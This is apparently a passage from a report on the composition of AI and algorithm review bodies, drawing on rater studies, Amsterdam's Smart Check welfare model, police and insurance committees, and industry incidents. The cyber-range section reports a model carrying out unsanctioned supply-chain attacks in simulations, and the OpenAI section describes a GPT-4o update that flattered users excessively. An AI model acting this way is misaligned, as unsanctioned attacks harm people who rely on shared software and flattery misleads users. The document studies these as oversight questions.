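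Models were more useful for sorting. Saakyan and colleagues trained two models to distinguish culturally sensitive items from items that every quadrant passed. The better one reached an F1 score of 0.72 (F1 combines the share of sensitive items found with the share of flagged items that were sensitive, and 1 is perfect). A body with little money for human raters could use such a model to decide which outputs the raters see first, though it would need some human ratings to train the model.

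### Earlier results from medicine and red-teaming

Two studies from 2024 compared assessors chosen for different kinds of knowledge. In *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues asked three groups to look for bias in answers that Google's Med-PaLM 2 model gave to medical questions. Some of the questions were ordinary, and others were written to provoke a biased reply. One group, the consumers, consisted of members of the American public without medical training.

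| Raters | Number of people | Answers biased by majority vote (of 238) | Single ratings that reported bias | Agreement within the group (alpha) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physicians | 11 | 4 | 8% | 0.09 |
| Health equity experts | 9 | 19 | 22% | 0.12 |
| Consumers | 262 | 50 | 43% | 0.02 |

Consumers reported bias in more than twelve times as many answers as physicians did. But consumers agreed with one another hardly more than chance would produce (last column), so the gap may not mean that the physicians missed bias. Consumers' ratings varied more with age than with anything else that Pfohl and colleagues recorded about them. Raters aged 18 to 24 reported bias 68% of the time, and those over 64 only 22% of the time. A consumer panel of retired people might have reported bias about as often as the equity experts did.

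The groups' ranking by how often they reported bias also depended on the material. On EquityMedQA, the main collection of adversarial questions, physicians reported bias in 14% of answers and equity experts in 13%. Consumers did not rate these answers.

The other study, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, concerned red-teaming. People tried to make a chatbot produce hate speech or stereotypes about a particular group, such as Black women, and others then judged whether it had broken the rules. Annotators who belonged to the group said that the chatbot had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of the conversations, and annotators from outside it said so in 41%. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. (The paper is inconsistent about the combined figure for outsiders, which is 39% in one place and 30% in another, so the separate figures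 are safer to use.)

Weidinger and colleagues also matched half of the attackers to the group they were attacking. In this experiment, belonging to the group changed how people judged faults but made no significant difference to how often their attacks succeeded. Judging and deciding are two of a review body's three jobs, so the result is not an argument against seats for affected people. It does suggest that putting them only on the red team would waste part of what they bring.

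### Better detection or a lower threshold

All these studies count flags, and a reviewer can raise more flags either by noticing more faults or by demanding less evidence before objecting. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, separates the two by comparing hits with false alarms. Suppose three reviewers each read the same 100 benefit letters, of which 20 are faulty.

| Reviewer | Faulty letters flagged (of 20) | Sound letters flagged (of 80) | All flags | d′ |
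| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 8 | 18 | 1.3 |
| B | 16 | 26 | 42 | 1.3 |
| C | 16 | 8 | 24 | 2.1 |

The last column is the usual measure of sensitivity,

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. B flags the most letters but is no better than A at telling faulty ones from sound ones. The city could get B's results from A by asking A to object whenever in doubt. It can't get C's results that way, so C is the only one of the three whose appointment adds knowledge.

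The calculation requires knowing which letters are faulty, but there is no authoritative record of which images are offensive or which answers are biased. The studies include some partial checks, whose results don't all agree.

The consumers in the medical study closely resemble B. They flagged often and agreed little, and Pfohl and colleagues suggest that some may have reported bias out of caution when a question called for expertise they lacked. The women in DIVE also flagged most of what the men flagged and some more, which is what a lower threshold would produce.

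Cultures, however, seem to differ in what they object to, not only in how strict they are. If one quadrant were simply stricter than the others, only that quadrant would ever object alone. In D3, raters from traditional, survival-oriented countries were alone in objecting to 289 items, but raters from secular, self-expressive countries were alone on 126, and the other two quadrants on 58 and 12. Chance explains some of these, since the groups were small, but probably not all. A difference in strictness would also not produce the pattern in STAR, where members of the group more often flagged indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders more often flagged conversations in which the chatbot failed to contradict a hateful user.

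In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, a later reanalysis of DIVE, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) asked whether a group's higher scores go with more severe items, separately from how freely the group uses the top of the scale. The result depended on whose scores they used as the benchmark for severity. With the policy raters as the benchmark, Latinx and East Asian raters' scores tracked finer differences in severity least well, although these groups separated safe from unsafe items about as well as others did. With the rest of the crowd as the benchmark, Black raters ranked lowest on both measures.

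Mishra and colleagues think the crowd's collective judgement may miss harms that a historically marginalised group perceives, and that the written policy may cover those harms better. They therefore don't read this result as a defect in Black raters. Their explanation is plausible, but the data would look the same if the group were just less consistent. Mishra and colleagues warn against using their measures to exclude groups, and suggest picking the most responsive raters within every group.

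Experts can also miss errors in the few cases where there is a right answer. Pfohl and colleagues included nine questions on known racial myths in medicine. Med-PaLM 2 repeated the false claim that Black and White patients differ in skin thickness, and only one of five physicians and one of five health equity experts flagged it. If each reviewer independently had a 20% chance of spotting such an error, a panel would need eleven reviewers for a better than 90% chance of catching it, but one person who knows the literature on the myth would be enough.

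### Blind users and the accessibility guidelines

Research on websites avoids much of this difficulty, because a person who can't complete a purchase has met a problem by any threshold. In *Guidelines are Only Half of the Story*, Power, Freire and colleagues (2012) asked 32 blind people to do ordinary tasks on 16 websites, such as booking concert tickets or finding council tax information. Ten people tried each site. The participants encountered 1,383 instances of problems and rated the severity of each.

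The researchers then checked every problem against version 2.0 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the international standard that technical reviewers use. The standard covered 50.4% of the problems, so a reviewer who applied it perfectly would have had no reason to look for the rest. One site's home page met the standard at its highest level, but users still encountered 51 problems on the site and rated six of them catastrophic.

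Reviewers don't apply the standard perfectly, either. Power and colleagues cite an experiment by Brajnik and others in which expert evaluators missed 32% of the true accessibility problems, while 20% of the problems they reported were not real. Combining the two studies gives only a rough estimate, because they used different sites and different definitions of a problem. But if experts find 68% of the problems the guidelines cover, and the guidelines cover half of the problems blind users encounter, the experts would find about a third of the problems those users encounter.

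The guidelines and websites of 2012 are long out of date, so 50.4% is not a current figure. The study also tested only blind users, who would not have noticed missing captions. A deaf user would notice them at once, and a technical reviewer can look up the requirement in the guidelines. Still, this experiment is the closest one here to the housing benefit letters, because claimants also have to act on what the system gives them. It supports having recipients try to file an appeal using a draft letter, rather than only asking them whether the letter seems fair.

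### Failures that only technical testing shows

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses cyber ranges to test whether a model can break into a company's network. These are simulated networks that experts build with the machines, services and weaknesses of real ones, and the model has to get through them by itself. Having people read the model's answers would not reveal whether it can do this, however varied the readers were.

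In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a test range that simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Even among technical testers, the finding depends on how many attempts they run. If the model's true success rate is 30%, a tester who runs the range once has a 70% chance of seeing it fail and might report that it can't complete the attack.

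The length of a run also matters. The institute let models use up to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a language model reads and writes. A tester whose budget covered only a tenth of that might stop a model before it reached the later steps of the attack.

Interpreting these results also takes technical knowledge. AISI acknowledges that the ranges have no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off an alert. Someone who knows networks can judge how much each omission matters. A reviewer who doesn't might wrongly dismiss the tests as unrealistic, or wrongly assume that anyone with the model can now break into any bank.

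Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also measures hacking ability. The OpenAI model solved 39% of the hard hacking challenges, compared with 17% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although neither solved any in the top category. Technical tests can also reveal a model's tendencies as well as its abilities. In September, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A user who saw only the finished work might never find out about such an attack.

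### How far results about raters apply to committees

A committee member can explain a disagreement to the others, whereas a rater's disagreement is just averaged with the other ratings. If one member says that a phrase in a letter is a familiar insult, the others can then recognise it, so the panel doesn't need a majority who already knew it. STAR used a limited version of this process. When two annotators disagreed widely, a third read both sets of reasons before deciding, and Weidinger and colleagues found that these arbitrators usually weighed the two arguments instead of just picking a side. Committees may therefore need fewer people from a given group than rater pools do.

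Members of a review body may also do worse than the raters in these experiments, who can't interrupt one another, don't know who is senior and have no reason to please the developer's managers. The experiments don't test whether a lone benefit recipient would maintain an objection after three engineers had called it unimportant.

The numbers also don't transfer directly to a review panel. In the DIVE simulation, a group's view prevailed because all five ratings on one side came from its members. One South Asian member on a panel of five would have much less influence. If that member scores an image 4 and the others score it 0, the average is 0.8, which is low enough for the image to pass under many thresholds.

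The AI studies also did not directly test lived experience, meaning knowledge gained by having been in the situation the system deals with. They used age, gender, ethnicity and country as substitutes, and none recruited people because they had, for example, lost a benefit or appealed against an automated decision. The weak link between these categories and judgement therefore does not show that lived experience adds little. The blind web users were chosen for their relevant experience, and they found what the standard had left out.

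Raters also judge only what researchers give them. A committee must first decide what to examine, which these experiments hardly test, although a carer or a security specialist may contribute most at that stage.

A committee doesn't have to represent the whole population in its own membership. The DIVE raters each received $22.50 for a session that lasted 37 minutes on average, so paying all 637 cost a little over $14,000 before fees. For a similar amount, a review body could pay hundreds of people to rate the outputs it is concerned about, and keep its few seats for those who can work out what to test and debate what the results mean.

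## What real reviews caught with and without affected people

The housing benefit model is hypothetical, but Amsterdam built a real system for a similar purpose. Smart Check screened welfare applications and flagged some for staff to investigate. We know an unusual amount about it because the city gave journalists several versions of the model and ran tests for them on its own data. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) follows the people involved, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* covers the numbers.

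### Smart Check and its reviewers

Before Smart Check, a caseworker read each application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the applicant's home unannounced. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, told the journalists that more than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted a model to take over the first check so that investigators would investigate fewer people and be right about a larger share of them.

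The model scored each application on 15 items, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, and flagged any application that scored above 0.56. It learned from 3,400 past investigations. The city chose a type of model that shows how much each item adds to the score, and left out gender and nationality.

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all reviewed and approved the project. The Participation Council, an advisory committee of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others from outside government, opposed it. Hans de Zwart, a former director of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom who advised the city informally, also opposed it.

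### What the Participation Council objected to

City staff presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021 and met it twice more. In March 2022 the council told the city to stop. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, it had three objections:

- treating a person's year of birth, among other things, as a sign of fraud was discriminatory;
- the city would process a great deal of personal data to find a small number of irregular applications;
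- the city was using algorithms on its citizens without transparency or democratic control.

The development team continued its work, but it removed age and some other variables and took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly.

The second objection was based on a figure in the council's letter, that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025), an article in a Dutch law journal, reports that Smart Check scored 1,582 applications in the later pilot and flagged 408 of them. If 3% of the 1,582 were fraudulent, or about 47, then even a model that caught all of them would have flagged about 360 others. The city's answer was that it was also looking for honest mistakes that could leave people in debt, and that its caseworkers were already investigating people who had done nothing wrong. But the council's argument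 depends on how bad it is to have an investigator go through your bank statements. Judging that doesn't require reading code, and several council members were better placed to do it than Deloitte was.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubts that the whole council would ever have supported Smart Check, because there was "too much emotion in that group" about the benefits system. If he is right, the city could learn little about this particular model from the council's opposition. Some evidence supports his view. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes research in which even a right of appeal only slightly raised benefit recipients' trust in AI welfare decisions and did not change their basic rejection of such decisions.

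Recipients' councils don't oppose every kind of check, though. In 2023 the ethics committee of the Dutch city of Groningen reviewed a plan to use outside data in enforcing benefit rules, and noted that the local council of benefit recipients had been positive about it. The plan may not have involved AI, so the comparison is loose. In any case, Amsterdam could check each reason its own recipients' council gave without deciding whether the members were too emotional.

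### What the engineers' bias tests found and corrected

The city's analysts ran their first model on recent applications in May 2022, two months after the council's letter. Investigators then checked the applications it had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

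How large the bias looks depends on how one measures it. Lighthouse Reports gives four measures for the first model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

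The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures, but it disadvantaged Dutch applicants on the last, since a flag against a Dutch person was more likely to be a mistake. The city decided to equalise the second measure to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly.

That choice has a consequence that is easy to miss. The figures in the table imply that about 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation. Suppose the analysts had succeeded completely, and the model wrongly flagged 14% of all applicants in both groups. It would then flag 14/53, or 26%, of the Dutch applicants who had done nothing to justify it, and 14/40, or 35%, of the non-Dutch ones. The model would pass the city's test while a blameless non-Dutch applicant was still about a third more likely to come under investigation. (The city also admitted that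 deciding which past cases "needed" investigation was partly subjective, so the 53% and 40% may reflect some bias of their own.)

An analyst can calculate these numbers for any measure, but choosing the measure means deciding who should bear the mistakes. Benefit recipients have as good a claim as anyone to take part in that decision. However, the Participation Council stopped working with the city after about six months, so it had no part in judging the corrected model.

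The analysts corrected the model by reweighting its training data. Among past cases that had needed investigation, they gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one. They did the opposite for cases that had not needed investigation. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion in the data. After retraining, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants.

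The analysts didn't try to correct any other bias, so the gap between men and women remained. Full-time parents were already wrongly flagged at a higher rate than other people, and the reweighting widened that gap. The city didn't know this because its analysis had never looked at whether applicants had children, and Lighthouse Reports found it later. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong also grew.

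The analysts deserve credit for also testing the caseworkers, which few organisations do before replacing people with a model. The caseworkers were biased in the other direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council who helped found Women on Welfare in the 1970s, was not surprised to hear that the old process discriminated. "We have always said that," she told the journalists. The city could apparently have learned this from the council years before it had the figures.

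### What the live pilot showed

By spring 2023 the city was confident in the model. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a government site that lists public bodies' algorithms, said that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and was better than a staff member at choosing which applications to investigate.

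The pilot ran on real applications from April to August 2023, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. Staff checked every flag using a list of six questions before passing a case on. Applicants could opt out, though none did.

The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. Lighthouse Reports couldn't fully explain the reversal. Part of the problem was that more than half of the cases in the training data had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. The model therefore predicted far more problems than there were, and the threshold of 0.56 was probably too low. Raising it would have been easy, but would not necessarily have removed the new bias.

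Chance may explain some of the gap. Suppose half of the 408 flags were wrong, and equal numbers of men and women applied. A 22% gap would then mean about 112 women and 92 men were wrongly flagged. Even if the model treated the sexes alike, a gap at least that large in either direction would appear about one time in six. A pilot of this size could reveal a very large bias, but it could not rule out a moderate one. This fits the city's conclusion that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

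Accounts of the model's accuracy conflict. According to both Çapkurt and openresearch.amsterdam, the city's evaluation found the model more effective than the manual process. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased, while the chance that a flagged application warranted investigation barely changed. The dispute is hard to settle because, as Lighthouse Reports also points out, the model replaced the caseworkers' first check during the pilot, so the two were never compared side by side.

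### Why the city stopped

In early November 2023 de Zwart advised the city to end the project, arguing that the model risked automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not rule out discrimination with certainty. The elected city council agreed the following April.

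Çapkurt objects to this reasoning because nobody can exclude bias with certainty. On this view, the city should have asked how much bias was acceptable and how to reduce the worst kinds. Çapkurt is vice-chair of the Personal Data Commission, which had approved the project, but the argument holds regardless. It also applies to the alternative, because when the city dropped Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysts had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, was uneasy about this, and so was an outside consultant, who asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than staff.

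The Participation Council got the result it wanted, but it is unclear whether the council caused it. Twenty months passed between its letter and the decision, and the alderman's stated reason was the bias analysis. The alderman also said that some parties would rightly have objected to a biased algorithm, so the expectation of criticism probably influenced the decision. The city abolished the council two months after the pilot ended in failure. Gemeente Amsterdam (2024) cited an evaluation that found the Participation Council system was not working properly, and said that the city would consult organisations that represent recipients in the meantime.

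### Faults in the model and objections to having it

The reviewers of Smart Check often argued about different things. Some of their concerns were about how the model worked, and others would have applied even if it had worked perfectly.

| Concern | Who raised it | About | What the city did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age counted as a sign of fraud | Participation Council | The model | Removed the variable |
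| Non-Western applicants wrongly flagged more often | City analysts | The model | Reweighted the data |
| Reweighting could leave bias against, say, migrant women | De Zwart | The model | Went ahead with the pilot |
| Parents wrongly flagged more often | Lighthouse Reports, afterwards | The model | Had not tested for it |
| Too much personal data for too little fraud | Participation Council | Having the system | Took more care with data but continued |
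| No democratic control | Participation Council | Having the system | Told elected councillors in March 2023, shortly before the pilot |
| Past behaviour is no basis for judging what citizens will do | De Zwart | Having the system | Continued until November 2023 |

The analysts found all the biases that were measured before the pilot, and the Participation Council probably couldn't have found them without the data. The council's objection to using age was useful, but an engineer who knew the recent history of Dutch fraud detection could have raised it too. The council's more distinctive contribution was to ask whether the city should be doing this at all. Its members and other advocates thought the real problems for people on welfare were the cost of living, the endless paperwork and the city's distrust of them. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were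 entitled to welfare but had not applied.

A bias test can't settle that question. Even a perfectly unbiased model would have scored every applicant's personal data to find a few frauds. Test results are still relevant to the objection, because a model that halved wrongful investigations would have been easier to call proportionate. But someone with authority has to decide how much intrusion is worth how much gain, and making that decision early costs less. Amsterdam made it late. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the elected council, learned of the project after the city had worked on it for years, and felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it. The city estimated that Smart Check cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

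A review body can avoid some of this confusion by recording objections to the system separately from bug reports. Otherwise engineers tend to treat an objection as a vague bug report and remove a variable or two, and the people who objected reasonably conclude that nobody listened.

### Three pilots by Data & Society

Data & Society, an American research institute, has tried to build reviews around affected people from the start. Its *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* page summarises the first three pilots. In each pilot, people from outside the developer helped to assess a system.

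| Place | System | Risk that participants raised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| San José | City software that detects objects in images | Criminalising homelessness |
| South Africa | Chatbot for survivors of gender-based violence | Making survivors relive the trauma |
| San Francisco | A company's wellness chatbot | Users coming to depend on it |

In San José the participants came from community organisations, so some of them were probably advocates rather than people who had been homeless themselves. In the South African pilot, with the organisations Kwanele and Mozilla, community members carried out a red-teaming exercise. Across the pilots, participants also worried about surveillance and sensitive data, and asked whether automation suited the problem, a question the Participation Council also asked in Amsterdam.

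Data & Society concludes that people don't need technical expertise in AI to challenge a system's premise or anticipate its consequences. The pilots provide three examples of such people challenging a premise, which is enough to support that part of the conclusion. Someone who works with homeless people can see what the police might do with a map of where homeless people sleep, without knowing how the software recognises a tent.

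The claim that participants anticipated consequences correctly needs more evidence. Someone would have to follow the systems into use and count how many of the predicted harms occurred and how many didn't. Data & Society also says that technical audits alone would have missed these risks, but its summary doesn't compare the participants' findings with a technical audit of the same systems. A competent auditor might well have thought of dependency on a wellness chatbot, which is a familiar worry, but seems less likely to have known which questions distress a survivor of violence.

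It's also hard to separate the participants' contribution from everyone else's. Data & Society's *The Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* (2024) describes methods that bring together community advocates, technical auditors, social scientists and tech workers. If a survivor and an auditor discuss a chatbot together, the resulting list of risks comes from both of them. That is an encouraging sign about mixed groups, but it's weaker evidence that the people without expertise would have done as well by themselves.

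According to the same account, the team had little control. One product changed drastically twenty minutes before the first workshop, and staff who had been working with the researchers lost their jobs. The team often had no final say over the outcome, and worried that by taking part it might be rubber-stamping harmful systems. But some partners said the researchers' presence allowed them to slow or refuse a project. According to the lab's summary, findings had influence when there was outside pressure, such as news coverage or a legal requirement. The Amsterdam team faced similar pressure, because it knew the project would not survive another discrimination scandal.

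### The West Midlands Police data ethics committee

The West Midlands committee is closer to a standing review body than the Data & Society workshops were. Since 2019 it has met at least every three months to advise an English police force on its data projects, which include a system for forecasting who will reoffend. *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024) is a study of the committee based on its papers and 26 interviews with committee members, the force's data scientists, police officers and people from the community.

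The committee's members are representatives of the force and of the elected commissioner who oversees it, police from elsewhere, lay people, and academics in subjects such as law, computer science, safeguarding and philosophy. The data scientists attend and present their projects, and a senior officer joins when needed to explain how the police would use the tool. The committee can only advise, and it has no budget of its own. The chief constable or the commissioner decides whether a project goes ahead.

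A lay member is not necessarily an affected person. For a tool that forecasts reoffending, the affected group includes people with convictions, their families and the victims of the crimes the police hope to prevent. A retired accountant with a clean record brings an outside view but none of that experience. Oswald and colleagues conclude that a committee like this succeeds only if it has "genuine representation from the community", engages openly with the public, and gives members time to understand the technical and legal issues. They give equal weight to having operational officers explain the context, so that members can consider the benefits and harms together. The way officers use a tool can make it matter more or less than its description suggests. For example, a tool that looks alarming on paper may matter little if officers use it only to plan a rota.

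The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner (2020) published committee members' comments from March 2020 on a national data project on modern slavery, along with the replies. One comment was a request for external legal advice, because the existing advice seemed to come from inside the police. The reply was that the advice did come from the joint legal department of two police forces, and that it was not clear what a second opinion would add. Another comment was that it was time for the project to start on public engagement and transparency. Both comments are about who has checked the project and who has heard about it, not about faults in the model, and a lawyer or a lay member could equally well have written them.

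Oswald and colleagues found that a committee with diverse independent voices can make police AI more valid and responsible. Northumbria University, in its summary of the study, adds that the committee did not get in the way of operational policing. Marion Oswald, who led the research, works at that university and has chaired the committee since it began. She presumably knows the committee better than any outsider could, but she is poorly placed to judge whether it has been worthwhile. The study did not compare the police force with one that had a differently composed committee or no committee.

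According to a yearly report on the committee's successor, the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner and the chief constable always give its advice due consideration, but they could do that and still reject all of it. The committee also keeps a tracker of its questions and recommendations for each project, and most of its documents are public. Readers can compare what members asked for with what the police did, which they can't do for most company committees.

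### Two reviews by insiders: Meta and OpenAI

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that set out what the company's chatbots could say. The rules allowed chatbots to have romantic or "sensual" conversations with children. According to Reuters, Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document. After Reuters asked about the passages, Meta removed them and said they were mistaken and inconsistent with its policies.

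A parent or a child protection worker on the panel might have stopped this. But unlike the problem with a carer's irregular payments, this fault could be seen without lived experience. Almost any adult who read the passage carefully would have objected to it. So either the reviewers did not read it carefully, or somebody objected and was overruled, or the reviewers had come to think of such conversations as normal for the product. An outsider would help most in the last case. In the first, a parent who received 200 pages and a short deadline might have missed the passage too. The Reuters report does not include what individual reviewers said, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

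On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering and agreeable. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI's account of the episode, says that automated tests had looked good and a trial with a small number of users had gone well, but some of the company's own expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

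The testers were mainly bothered by the model's tone and style but did not pinpoint the problem, and OpenAI had no release test that measured flattery. It was therefore weighing a vague complaint from a few people against favourable statistics from many. OpenAI has since promised to give such qualitative judgements more weight and to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release. As far as outsiders know, no reviewer at Meta raised the alarm, so adding members might help in a case like that. At OpenAI, some people did raise concerns, but the process had no good way of using them. Adding members there would do little unless the company also changed how it weighs their views.

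The trial users complicate the argument for consulting affected people, because the update would change their own conversations and yet their reactions were misleading. A person may like a flattering answer at the time and still object, on reflection, to a machine that agrees with everything. Clicks and short trials capture the immediate reaction. A panel is more likely to learn users' considered views if it gives them time to compare several long conversations and asks what the model might do to someone in a crisis.

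### Why these cases can't prove that membership caused the result

In each of these reviews, the groups differed in access as well as membership, which partly explains why they caught different things. Amsterdam's analysts had thousands of records and several years, while the Participation Council had presentations and a few meetings. The council might have found the bias against migrants if the city had given it the data and its own statistician, and the analysts would have found very little from a presentation alone.

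Organisations also choose whether to invite affected people, and those that do are likely to differ in other ways from those that don't. Amsterdam consulted benefit recipients, tested its model for bias and published its plans, all after national scandals over welfare algorithms. A city that cautious may be more likely to stop a bad project whoever sits on its committees. A city that consulted nobody might also never have measured the bias, in which case its project would have looked like a success.

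The cases we hear about are also skewed toward failures. The Meta and OpenAI cases came to light because something went wrong, and people rarely publish investigations of insider panels that caught a fault. Suppose that 950 out of 1,000 review bodies have only insiders and 50 include affected people, and that one in ten of each kind lets through something scandalous. Newspapers would report 95 scandals from insider panels and five from mixed ones. Readers would probably blame the insiders, even though membership made no difference.

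The causes of small steps in a case are easier to trace than the causes of its outcome. The Participation Council objected to the use of age, and the development team then removed it. This is decent evidence that the council affected the model, because the order of events is clear and the city itself connects the two. But the team was already trying to avoid variables that lead to bias, and might have dropped age a few months later anyway. A record like the West Midlands tracker would help show whether the council caused the change if it also included who first raised each concern and what the developers had planned before they heard it.

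## Choosing people to speak for affected groups

Amsterdam's Participation Council mixed benefit recipients with advocates, the San José pilot invited community organisations, and the West Midlands police committee has lay members who may never have had trouble with the police. These groups know different things, though people tend to call all of them "the community". An official who asks for a community representative without saying which kind leaves an important choice to chance.

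### Four sources of members

| Source | What they know | Whom they answer to | Main costs | What they tend to miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People with lived experience | What a decision does to a household, including details that no file records | Usually nobody | Fees, travel, care for dependants, preparation | How common their own problem is |
| Staff of advocacy organisations | Patterns across many complaints, and the law | Their board and funders, sometimes members | Low if the employer pays their salary | People who never complain, and issues outside the organisation's cause |
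| Front-line professionals, such as caseworkers or nurses | Ordinary cases, and how staff really use software | Their employer, often a professional body too | Cover for their shifts | What happens after people leave the office, and faults in their own practice |
| Citizens drawn by lot | What people without a special stake find acceptable after hearing the evidence | Nobody | Invitations, fees for many people, neutral organisers | Rare situations |

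Gilman's *Democratizing AI* describes Joe Clark, who lost a food service job in the pandemic and applied for unemployment insurance. Clark had to upload identity documents to a state website that didn't fully work on smartphones, which a third of low-income people use to get online. Anyone who had tried to file a claim on a phone could have pointed out the problem. A caseworker might not know about it, because people who give up on the website never reach a caseworker. An advocate would know if enough of those people had called for help.

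Other faults are hard to see from a single case, as with the false fraud accusations in the Dutch childcare benefits system. An advice worker who has handled forty carers' wrongly refused claims can see a pattern, and a caseworker who also sees the claims that went smoothly can judge how unusual those refusals are. But the caseworker may be reviewing a model that their own manager bought, which gives them a strong reason to soften their criticism. The city could avoid this by appointing a caseworker from a neighbouring city.

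Selection by lot usually has two stages. Organisers invite a large random sample of residents, then draw members from those who accept so that the group matches the population on characteristics such as age, sex and education. The second stage corrects for the fact that some kinds of people accept more often, though it can't correct for everything that makes a person say yes. The method makes it hard for a company to pick its friends, but it is a poor way to find rare knowledge. If a group makes up a share s of the population, the chance that a draw of n people includes at least one of its members is

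1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If carers who claim housing benefit are 1% of residents, a random draw of 12 residents has an 11% chance of including at least one, and a draw of 100 has a 63% chance. A lottery is therefore more useful for judging faults than for finding them. For example, randomly chosen residents could consider whether to accept two more wrongful refusals per thousand claims if everyone gets an answer three weeks sooner. The city could also draw lots among its own claimants, which would raise the chance of including a carer. This requires a list of the people affected, and a list of current claimants leaves out those who gave up.

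### The consumer representatives of American insurance regulators

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which the chief insurance regulators of the American states set common standards, has given consumer representatives a standing role since the early 1990s. The representatives commit to two years, attend three national meetings a year as well as virtual ones, and present consumers' views to the regulators, who also hear from the industry and make the decisions.

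NAIC (2026) lists 43 representatives for this year, 23 of them "funded". The funding covers travel but not time, which affects who can take part. The list gives an organisation for 38 of the 43, and four of the other five have university links. Judging by job titles and employers, at least 25 work on health. According to NAIC minutes, the programme's board discussed in 2025 how to attract people who know property and casualty insurance, especially those with experience of homeowners' insurance. An open call therefore doesn't produce a balanced panel by itself, because the applicants come from fields where somebody already pays people to do this work.

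A board of six regulators and six consumer representatives chooses the representatives, but under the rules in NAIC (2024), the regulators on the board choose its consumer members. Removing a representative takes four votes from each half of the board, which is a real protection, although regulators picked both halves. Applicants must show that they can advocate in a "collegial, respectful and professional manner". Fair-minded regulators could run this system well, but others could use it to fill the board with people who rarely challenge them.

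Birny Birnbaum, who runs the Center for Economic Justice, gave up a funded place as a consumer representative in 2009. Birnbaum told PropertyCasualty360 (2009) that more than a thousand paid industry representatives faced a handful of consumer representatives, whose total budget was $120,000. These are an advocate's figures, but Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor who was also a funded representative, agreed that most consumer representatives had other jobs and little time to press their views between meetings. Paying each of the 43 representatives $500 a day for 20 days a year would now cost $430,000, or about 0.2% of the $186.3 million that NAIC (2025) budgeted for its expenses in 2026.

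The representatives bring up faults that regulators could easily miss. In the August minutes (NAIC, 2026), Bonnie Burns of California Health Advocates described a life insurance add-on that is marketed as free and pays out early if the customer becomes chronically ill. The customer learns the cost only when making a claim, and it can exceed the death benefit available to pay for care. At the same meeting, a commissioner asked the representatives to research a new kind of primary care arrangement, so regulators evidently find them useful.

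Their influence on decisions is harder to judge. Hilton (2025) reports in *NAIC health panel to study 'affordability,' other disparities in 2026* that in November 2025 a committee added affordability and continuity of coverage to its tasks for 2026, which satisfied 23 representatives who had written to ask for changes. They had less success with AI. Consumer groups wanted the regulators' 2023 bulletin on insurers' use of AI to address proxy discrimination, in which a neutral-looking factor such as a credit record stands in for race or another protected characteristic. The bulletin doesn't mention it. Kathleen Birrane, the commissioner who led the work, told Hilton (2025), in *Switching Sides*, that regulators fundamentally disagreed about the concept and would not have adopted a bulletin that included it. These two cases are too few to show whether representatives can generally add topics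 to an agenda more easily than they can win rules that the industry might find costly, and giving them a vote would not have settled the regulators' disagreement.

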